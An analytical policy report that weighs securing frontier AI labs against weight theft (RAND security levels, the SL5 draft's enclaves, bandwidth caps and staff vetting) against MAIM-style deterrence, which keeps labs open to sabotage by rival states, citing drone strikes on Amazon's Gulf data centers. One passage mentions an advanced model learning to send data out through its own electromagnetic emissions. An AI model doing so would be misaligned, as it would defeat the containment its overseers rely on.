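# Securing AI labs against theft while leaving them open to rival strikes

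## Model weights, AI data centers and the threat to sabotage them

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI models in very large data centers. Governments now treat these models as a matter of national security, and advice on how to protect the sites that hold them has followed. Security specialists want the sites isolated and guarded well enough that even a major power's spies couldn't steal a model. Some deterrence theorists, however, want rival states to remain able to find the sites and, if necessary, disable them. Both groups fear a race between states to build AI that far exceeds human ability, and much of what they recommend is compatible, but not all of it.

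### What a thief takes

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this across trillions of words. The trained model then uses the weights to process new text, which is how it does everything from translating a contract to finding a flaw in software.

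Training takes so much hardware because of all that repetition. RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights from an American policy research organization, cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A GPU is the chip that does the arithmetic, and a GPU-year is one such chip working for a year. One chip would take thousands of years, so developers run many at the same time. For example, a job of 6,000 GPU-years occupies 24,000 chips for three months. The chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so developers pack them together on fast cables, and every chip draws power and gives off heat. GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million is now small compared with the billions of dollars that *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives as the cost of hardware for frontier development.

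Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimates that models of that period cost under half a cent to run per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thousand tokens come to about 750 words, so $78 million would pay for about 12 trillion words. This gap makes theft attractive, because a thief with the weights avoids paying for the training, data collection and research behind the model. According to RAND, the thief would also need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and an expert might be able to work it out from the weights.

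Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which makes them slow to sneak out over a monitored network, but a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. Once a copy leaks, the owner can't undo it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak required an intelligence service.

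### What a state gains by theft

Copying a rival's best model mainly helps a state catch up faster, since it gains the results of years of work in a day. The state can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worries about governments using powerful models to secure permanent military superiority or to repress their own people, and it quotes Vice President Vance's 2025 warning that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" for their armed forces and surveillance.

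Model weights become more valuable to steal if models start to do AI research themselves. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that a frontier model's value to its lab will then come increasingly from internal research rather than sales to customers. Stealing such a model would be more like stealing a research department than a product, although the thief could run only as many copies as its chips allowed.

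Stolen weights also become outdated, so a thief who wants to keep up needs the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. Stolen techniques could therefore save a rival years. They are also harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an engineer can reveal one in conversation.

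A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in to steal its weights. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this through millions of requests to American models, and said it had cut the time and money the companies needed to train their own. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so theft is a much greater threat to a lab that keeps its strongest model for internal use.

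### The threat to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

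They argue that a state with sole access to AI scientists better than any human ones might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint. As Hendrycks and Khoja write, Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use such a system peacefully. Rivals, and even allies, would also worry that the state might lose control of the system. They conclude that capable states would threaten to disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and would do so before the project finished.

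This is partly a prediction that states will resort to sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. It is also advice to make the threat orderly, with known triggers and graded responses, so that a frightened government can respond without going to war. The clearest trigger Hendrycks and Khoja name is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that design their successors with no human doing the research.

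The graded responses form an escalation ladder:

1. Spying. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far along it is. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they need no new orders for this, since watching rivals' technology is already their job.
2. Covert sabotage. A recruited insider tampers with data or chips, or a hacker quietly degrades the training, and the model comes out worse than its developers expected. They may never learn why.
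3. Open cyberattack, for instance on the systems that cool the chips or on the power plants that feed them. The victim now knows that somebody attacked.
4. Kinetic attack: a missile, bomb, drone or raid against the data center.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

On the lower rungs, a state that corrupts a single training run does damage and also shows its displeasure and its willingness to go further. The attack itself removes the danger, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attacker after the fact. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that the scheme can deter even when the victim can't prove who attacked. Critics dispute much of this, including whether the threat of losing a project would deter a determined competitor.

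The options for sabotage have to stay usable, and for now they mostly are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centers take up too much room and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, that security at most labs is "remarkably lax", and that powerful states could cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The 2025 strategy paper proposed formal understandings between states not to fortify data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja repeat the advice in a softer form, saying that states should avoid protecting AI development against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. They think that if a state does so anyway and dismisses demands for talks, others will have "ample confirmation" that it means harm.

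### The demand to keep weights from every spy service

Security specialists want to fix the labs' lax defenses. The SL5 Task Force, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, calls for protection that can withstand operations by the most capable states, a standard known as SL5 after the top step of RAND's five-level scale. Thiergart and Tzfati, who belong to the task force, plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force says that current best practice at the labs falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI begins to automate AI research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers should be legally required to protect their weights and to work with government against major threat actors.

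MAIM's supporters also want good information security, because states need it to keep advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But Hendrycks and Khoja list the same lax security that alarms the task force among the reasons sabotage is feasible, so a lab that protects itself against theft removes one of those reasons.

The two demands will also be strongest at the same time and for the same lab. Thiergart and colleagues give a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5, and Hendrycks and Khoja single out that same activity as grounds for disruption.

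### Four things a rival might want

Hostile acts against an AI site differ by aim, and arguments about protection go wrong when people run the aims together.

Watching a site means learning how many chips it has, what its owner is training and how close the work is to completion. Stealing means obtaining a usable copy of the weights or the secrets. The owner still has the model afterward and may not notice the theft. Sabotaging means making the project fail or fall short while leaving the building standing. Destroying means wrecking the chips, the building or its power supply by force.

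MAIM depends on watching rivals' AI projects and on a credible threat to sabotage or destroy them, which doesn't require stealing anything. But theft, watching and sabotage can all begin with the same break-in, so a lab that tries to block theft completely will also hinder the other two. An intruder who can read the weights can try to copy them, and one who can also write to the file can corrupt them. A security team that finds such an intruder on the network has no good way to tell which they will try next, and would be foolish to wait and see.

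A hypothetical company trains its models on one campus in open country, visible to satellites. Over a year, it cuts every network connection to the outside world (an air gap), vets its staff the way an intelligence agency would, posts armed guards, and puts a very thick concrete roof over the main hall. A rival government watches all this and asks which of the changes were directed at it.

An air gap is the standard defense against thieves who work from abroad over the internet, and it also shuts out hackers a rival might send to spoil a training run. Vetting is as likely to catch a technician who would doctor the data as a clerk who would smuggle out a drive. Guards stop burglars and would hinder a small raiding party, but they can't stop a missile. These measures therefore remove most of the rival's covert options before construction begins, but the rival could still disable the campus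 by going straight to the fourth rung.

A thicker roof, by contrast, does nothing to stop theft, so a rival will reasonably conclude that the owner expects bombs. The rival may then see the other three changes as preparation for bombing too, even if the owner made them purely out of fear of spies. The owner may be truthful in saying that those changes were meant to prevent theft, but the rival can see only the construction.

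### Securing and hardening

In this report, securing means protecting weights and secrets against theft, and hardening means protecting a site against physical attack by burying it, building it to resist blast or surrounding it with air defenses. The air gap, the vetting and the guards secure the campus, and the roof hardens it. Neither term covers hiding a site or spreading its work over many places, though these can also put a project out of a rival's reach.

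The literature does not always use "hardening" in this sense. Thiergart and colleagues describe the rooms that hold protected models as "physically hardened environments", by which they mean windowless, soundproofed rooms with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, alarms, double-doored entrances that admit people one at a time, and shielding that stops electronic signals from leaking out where someone could read them. These features are meant to defeat burglars and eavesdroppers, though a reader who knows the term from the MAIM debate might picture a bunker. Computer security specialists also speak of hardening a laptop or a server, meaning closing off the ways into it. Hendrycks and Khoja use the word in yet another sense when they write of hardening AI development against sabotage, which could cover an air gap as well as a bunker.

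The objectives of the SL5 draft are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the protected models. Confidentiality means that nobody has stolen the models, integrity that nobody has altered them, and availability that the owner can still use them, so a lab that meets all three has also defended itself against sabotage. The draft does allow a narrower choice, because the construction rules for a building depend on whether its owner is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage. Governments that wanted to promise each other not to harden their data centers would have to specify that the promise rules out thick concrete and air defenses but allows windowless rooms, and state whether it allows air gaps.

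## What makes an AI site strikable

A state that threatens to disable a rival's data center has to be able to do it. A site is strikable when the attacker can find it, reach the equipment inside, do enough damage to stop the work, and count on repairs taking a long time. All four conditions have to hold, so an owner can put a project out of reach by preventing any one of them.

| Condition | What the rival needs | What defeats it |
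|---|---|---|
| Find | The location, and some idea of what runs there | Concealment of the site, or of which site does the important work |
| Reach | A way to get a weapon to the equipment | Hardening: air defenses on the way in, rock or concrete around the equipment |
| Damage | Enough wrecked chips, power or cooling to halt the project | Dispersal over many sites |
| Slow recovery | Long repairs, and nowhere else for the owner to carry on | Spare capacity at another site |

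A rival can also reach a site with malware or a recruited insider, and concrete does nothing about either.

Partial defenses also lower a strike's chance of success. Suppose a rival is 90 percent sure that each of the four conditions holds, and the conditions are independent. Its chance of success is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the owner then acquires enough spare capacity to cut the rival's confidence in the last condition to 50 percent, the chance of success drops to about 36 percent.

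How long recovery must take depends on what the rival fears. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. A week of repairs would hardly matter on that timescale, but six months might.

### Finding and reaching a site

Frontier campuses are too big to hide easily. The United Arab Emirates planned its main AI project, which is to draw 5 gigawatts of power, as a single campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) in Abu Dhabi. The exact location was not public, but in April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video in which they showed a map of the site and boasted that nobody could hide anything from them. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the project who said the map was accurate, and the site is near an air base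 that hosts American troops.

A rival can't tell from a data center's location what its chips are doing, and the work is probably easier to hide than the building. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a rival may struggle to judge how capable or threatening an AI project is even when it is developed in the open. If a company had ten similar campuses and used one for the work a rival fears, satellite photos would show similar halls and cooling equipment at all ten.

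How easily a rival can strike a site depends partly on where it is. The UAE lies across the Gulf from Iran, within range of cheap drones, while China would need long-range missiles to hit a campus in Texas. Guards and fences do little to stop either kind of attack. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, notes that the physical security of Amazon's data centers is meant mainly to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones.

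Air defenses could change that. The UAE's redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cautions that such measures are costly and may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones, or against an attack on the power supply outside the fence. The analyst Jesse Marks, quoted in Jones's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (2026), is more optimistic. He argues that computing sites are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have defended for decades. On this view, the risk depends on whether governments extend the same defenses to data centers or treat them as ordinary commercial property.

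### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers

The best evidence on damage and recovery comes from the Iran war. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and storage to other businesses and runs data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. On March 1, 2026, objects hit one of the UAE sites and started a fire, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. The fire department shut off power to the building and its generators, leaving the site without backup power.

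AWS later confirmed that the objects were drones. They had struck two facilities in the UAE directly, and another had come down near a third, in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back one another up, so that customers can keep working if a fire or power cut disables one of them. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes how this broke the recovery plans of customers who had relied on the other zones. Three large Emirati banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down.

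AWS told its customers to restore their systems from remote backups and send their traffic to other regions, in Europe, the United States or Asia. Some could not legally do so, because government agencies, banks and hospitals in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country. According to Christian, those customers had to put up with the downtime.

The damage lasted for months. *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reported that about two months after the first strikes, some UAE workloads still ran normally, but Iran had hit the sites several times and AWS expected repairs to take months more. In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, that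 AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure, and that most customers had by then re-established their operations elsewhere.

The damage from March 1 accounts for only part of the six months. Cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months later, and Iranian state media claimed to have destroyed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. AWS was also trying to rebuild in a war zone, for customers it had already advised to leave. A government that badly wanted its AI project back after a single peacetime strike would probably rebuild faster.

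### From cloud services to training runs

A frontier training site shares the weaknesses that the drones exposed. It needs enormous amounts of power and cooling, so an attacker may not need to hit the chips. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

Suppose a training run needs 24,000 chips for three months. If a missile destroys a hall containing a quarter of them on the first day, the other 18,000 can finish the run in four months, provided they still have power and cooling, so the attacker has risked a war for a one-month delay. If the missile instead hits a substation that feeds every hall, the whole run stops until the owner replaces the equipment, even though the chips are undamaged. To do enough damage, an attacker must therefore hit either most of the chips or something that all of them depend on. Separate power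 and cooling for each hall would make such a shared target much harder to find.

The biggest difference between a training site and the AWS sites is recovery. AWS customers could move because AWS had similar servers in other countries. A lab that still has its files needs another large cluster of closely connected chips to run them on, and few such clusters are idle. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Replacing the chips could also be slow, especially if the attacker blocks the supply of new ones. Brookings describes training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild.

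A big company does have a reserve in the chips it uses to answer customers' questions. Brookings reports that this work appears to take a growing share of AI computing. In an emergency, a lab could turn customers away and train on those chips instead. But companies often spread them across many sites to be near users, and they may lack the fast links that training needs. A lab with a second training campus of similar size would be in a much stronger position, because a rival would have to know about both campuses and hit both.

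Dispersal within a country may protect less than it appears to. Amazon had already spread its UAE region over three sites. Engineers planning for fires and power cuts can assume that two sites will seldom fail on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit them together. The UAE is now considering wider dispersal, and Reuters' sources expect the 5-gigawatt campus to become a network of data centers across the country, partly in response to the strikes. The government therefore has a reason to disperse that is unrelated to a bid for AI dominance. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is going ahead at the site on Iran's map, with some added protection against air attack. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

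Spreading a single training run over several sites is harder than spreading cloud services, because long distances slow the traffic between chips. Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed training to make AI projects less dependent on particular facilities. If they are right, a rival would need to strike many places at once, which would look much more like the start of a war than a warning. For now, dividing a 5-gigawatt project among five sites would still leave each site very large and visible.

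### Putting a data center underground

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that burying data centers is impractical. They expected construction to take three to five times as long and total spending to reach several hundred billion dollars. They also said that chips would be hard to cool underground and that a rival might attack the site before it was finished.

A building cost of several hundred billion dollars is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the industry now spends that much in a matter of months. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending this year.

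Prices for individual bunkers support the same conclusion. Larry Hall, who owns the bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that a nuclear-hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of building above ground. If a 1-gigawatt campus needs 4 million square feet of floor, the underground shell would cost $8 billion instead of $4 billion. Stargate UAE is priced at $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, so burying a site like it would add about 13 percent. At that rate, $340 billion would pay for ten buried gigawatts, twice the capacity planned for the entire UAE campus.

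Hall's figure is an unreliable basis for a project of that size because it excludes energy, cooling and servers, and most of Hall's clients want something smaller than a city block. Still, the shell would have to cost more than three times Hall's figure to match the cost of everything inside it.

Estimates of how long an underground facility takes to build differ widely. Hall says more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Applying the 2025 strategy paper's multiplier of three to five to those above-ground times gives four and a half to fifteen years. Hall sells bunkers and has an incentive to make them sound quick to build, but even a three-year wait would let a company's competitors train several generations of models in ordinary buildings. Construction of Stargate UAE, for example, began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Hendrycks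 and Khoja similarly say that defending against sabotage in the near term would trade off heavily with competitiveness.

The delay also gives a rival time to act. Excavating space for a gigawatt of computing would take fleets of trucks and leave heaps of rock, all visible from orbit. Until the roof was finished, the site would be about as easy to hit as any other. Iran has already threatened an AI site during construction, naming Stargate UAE as a target before the first phase was complete.

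Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a 1-gigawatt site has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat around the clock, as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies in electricity. Even if the data center is buried, water or air has to carry that heat to the surface, and much of the cooling and power equipment stays exposed unless the owner also has an underground power station and an underground river for cooling. A rival that couldn't break into the cavern could still shut the site down by hitting the cooling towers and power lines. The chips would survive, however, and they are probably the hardest part to replace, so burial would shorten the recovery even if it didn't prevent the outage.

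Smaller underground sites are practical. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, and the UAE is considering mountain sites for its most sensitive data, including military data. Such a site might be large enough to run a finished model, even if it was far too small to train one. Once a state had moved a finished model there, a threat to bomb the training campus would come too late to deprive the state of the model, so a rival that relies on such threats has to act while training is still going on.

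### Retaliation instead of concrete

A strikable site can still be safe if attacking it would start a war that the attacker isn't willing to fight. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem for MAIM. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The Chinese government would have to consider that risk before hacking an American AI project, and a missile attack on a data center would probably be even riskier.

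An owner can deter a strike by making the site harder to destroy or by threatening retaliation, and more of one makes up for less of the other. Let *s* be the chance that a strike succeeds and *D* the harm the attacker expects if it lets the rival's project finish. Let *r* be the chance that the victim answers with war, and *W* the harm of that war. Striking makes sense for the attacker only if *s* × *D* is greater than *r* × *W*. If the attacker thinks domination by its rival would be about as bad as war, *D* and *W* cancel out, and it should strike whenever *s* is greater than *r*. At the site where a strike has a 66 percent chance of success, the owner then has to make war look at least 66 percent likely. If spare capacity has cut the attacker's chance to 36 percent, war only has to look 36 percent likely. The owner can lower *s* by building, which takes years, or raise *r* with a speech,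 which works only if the attacker believes it.

A threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter a strike on an AI site. A president might not follow through on a threat to start a nuclear war over a data center, and a rival who expected to lose everything if the project succeeded might strike anyway. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the case for MAIM as a chain of premises, the last of which is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. A threat of retaliation relies on the opposite premise, that China would back down first. The technology doesn't determine which government fears war more, so both would have to guess, and both could be wrong.

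Hendrycks and Khoja use the same nuclear threat to argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They say that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has wanted to find out exactly where the line is. But if a vague threat has kept hackers from taking down the American power grid, a similar threat might keep them away from an American AI lab, which would also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Their example therefore supports Wildeford and Delaney at least as much as it supports their own argument.

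American power did not deter Iran from attacking Amazon's data centers. Deterrence was especially weak because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so it had much less to lose by provoking them. The data centers were also outside the United States and belonged to a private company, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked for supporting the American military. Attacking a frontier lab on American soil in peacetime would be far riskier. The risk of attacking frontier sites in the Gulf falls somewhere in between, and Brookings warns that concentrating training clusters abroad could draw the United States into additional commitments to defend them.

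Threats of retaliation work best against attacks that the victim can see and trace. A missile usually has an obvious sender, but a secretly corrupted training run may look like bad luck or bad engineering, and even a victim who suspects foul play may not know whom to punish. A government that relied on retaliation to protect its AI labs would still need good information security against covert sabotage.

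## What it takes to keep a state from stealing weights

People who discuss AI lab security usually measure it on a scale from RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights. Fifteen are ordinary computer intrusion, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other eighteen involve wiretaps and leaked signals, compromised suppliers, bribed or blackmailed staff, and physical entry, up to an armed break-in or a takeover by soldiers. One unprotected route can be enough, so excellent software security can't make up for careless hiring.

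### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the size of the operation they can mount, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget | Guarding of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Whatever the cloud provider has |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Guards, and a log of visitors |
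| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path to the machines |
| SL4 | Leading spy services on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Guards and electronic systems on every route in |
| SL5 | The most capable spy services on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Several armed guards at all times |

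The experts scored each route for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Criminal gangs score 1 at getting a spy hired at the company, while a spy service scores 3 on a standard operation and 5 on a top-priority one. RAND then places each defense at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route that the defense blocks. A lab at SL3 can therefore leave open some routes that only states are likely to use.

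Each level includes everything below it and adds redundancy. RAND asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. An attacker with an even chance of beating each layer would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. These figures assume the layers are independent, which they would not be if one bribed administrator had access to several of them.

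RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would do much to hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible.

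In the SL5 draft (version 0.1, March 2026), Thiergart and colleagues try to turn the top security level into requirements a lab could build to. They wrote it as a supplement to the US government's general catalog of security controls, and limited this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce.

### The air-gapped network and its enclaves

Under the draft, a lab develops, trains and internally uses its protected models on an air-gapped network. The network can span several data centers and a remote office, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether even this would keep a state out of a long-distance link.

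Weight enclaves are smaller isolated areas inside this network. Training a model, running it, fine-tuning it and studying its inner workings all require the weights, so they take place in an enclave. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so researchers who want to write a program and try it right away have to do so in the wider network. A protected model doing automated research can design experiments from inside an enclave, but the experiments run outside it, on confined machines with few privileges.

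Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network may connect enclaves directly. Labs have to move models between sites on encrypted drives. These rules make it much harder to train one model at several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might train by swapping updates once a day by courier instead of constantly, but they acknowledge that distributed training may not be feasible under the rules. A lab that follows them will probably keep each training run on one campus, where a rival could strike it more easily.

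Data also has to enter the network, and an attacker can plant corrupted examples in material that a lab collects for training. The draft therefore requires a separate staging area where software screens all incoming data and people review what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

A lab can't meet the requirements for chips on its own. Chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, which makes the chips a target for anyone who controls the server around them or can open the case. The draft therefore requires chips that lock the host server out of their memory, encrypt traffic to neighboring chips, run only signed code and resist tampering. Current products don't meet these requirements. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the server's main processor, and commercial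 chipmakers don't design against physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to persuade a chipmaker well before then.

### How long a copy takes to leave

An intruder who gets past all these defenses still has to move a very large file. The draft requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft.

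Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An intruder could copy them out in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower connection gives the security team half a year to find the intruder instead of half an hour, and the lab may have a better model by the time the transfer finishes.

Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the size of the cap, but RAND suggests figures. At SL4, the network connections together should carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave the isolated network by any means, including discs that people carry out. RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file, because a copy that stores each weight less precisely can still work well, and part of a model may be enough to provide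 dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Limit on data leaving | Time for all 2 terabytes | Time for a useful tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5 percent of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |

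On RAND's assumption, the 1-megabit line is too fast because it would carry out a useful copy in under three weeks. It is about 40 times as fast as RAND's SL4 limit allows. The SL5 limit applies in addition to the SL4 limit, though it looks looser, and several people have to review and approve anything that leaves. RAND also wants each disc to hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, so a thief using discs would have to get at least a hundred past the reviewers.

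The experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Much depends on what the lab wants to do with the model. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, plenty for a research staff but far too little for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only the plan of an experiment for a weaker model to carry out.

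Caps work because weights are much bigger than anything else that needs to leave. They do almost nothing to protect research secrets. Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a conference talk, that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. A 100-kilobyte file would cross the 1-megabit line in less than a second.

### Rooms, alarms and stray signals

The draft bases its requirement for windowless, soundproofed rooms on ICD 705, the directive that governs where American officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues extend the rules to every place where someone can access the protected network, so the San Francisco office would need such a room too. Everything inside has to be wired, and cameras and microphones are banned.

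Sensors cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the interior. If an alarm goes off, someone has to respond within 15 minutes if staff lock the protected material in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if they leave it out. Because running servers can't be locked in containers, the 5-minute rule would presumably apply to a data hall. Police are unlikely to reach a remote campus that quickly, so the owner would need its own response staff on site.

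According to RAND, many experts think a computer's stray signals carry data too slowly to leak an entire model. But the signals can leak an encryption key, which is tiny and may unlock the model. The draft requires labs to shield the room against emissions, filter its power supply, and put the machines that process protected weights in shielded cabinets. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for the cabinets, which is that an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its own emissions. They still ask whether less weakening would be enough.

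The draft requires cables that carry enclave traffic out of the room to run through protected, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted. The US rules for classified rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic. But the draft is more lenient than government practice on inspection, because the company's own security chief certifies the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, and a company in a race would have an incentive to approve its own rooms.

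### The people with access

Walls and bandwidth caps do less to stop theft by employees with authorized access. The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access up to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff in the middle level have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those above them also have to give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

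Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. These rules are meant to force a spy service to recruit two people instead of one.

Experts disagree about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND sets limits as early as SL3: 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface with capped output, 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be safe unless the number with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

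Private vetting also has limits that more money won't remove. A company can check only the records the law lets it see, and privacy rules in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is as close to government clearance as a private company can feasibly get, and that labs may need the government's help to go further.

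Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that the government's clearance system would not suit labs, because clearances take too long and a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. She also argued that dividing research into strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. Her objections help explain why the draft has private vetting and lets a lab keep an office in San Francisco.

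### Armed guards, soldiers and concrete

SL5 requires armed guards, which a private company can hire, but not soldiers or protection against bombs. RAND's benchmark for the level includes "multiple armed guards" and electronic security at all times, weekly inspections of the equipment, and personal protection for executives and others who might face threats. It also requires protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence, though without government accreditation.

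RAND includes armed attack among its 38 routes. Its example of an armed break-in is the fourth burglary in two years at a Chicago data center, where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole servers. Armed guards are a sensible defense against that. For a military takeover, RAND cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers forced their way into data centers across the country. It judges that seizing a data center would not be too difficult for a state, but that the cost would be enormous and the victim would probably retaliate. Nothing in the SL5 benchmark would hold off an army, so a lab would have to rely on its government to deter one.

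None of RAND's five benchmarks includes burial, blast-resistant walls, air defenses or any other measure against missiles, bombs or drones. One would expect this from a study of theft, since bombing a lab doesn't give the attacker its weights.

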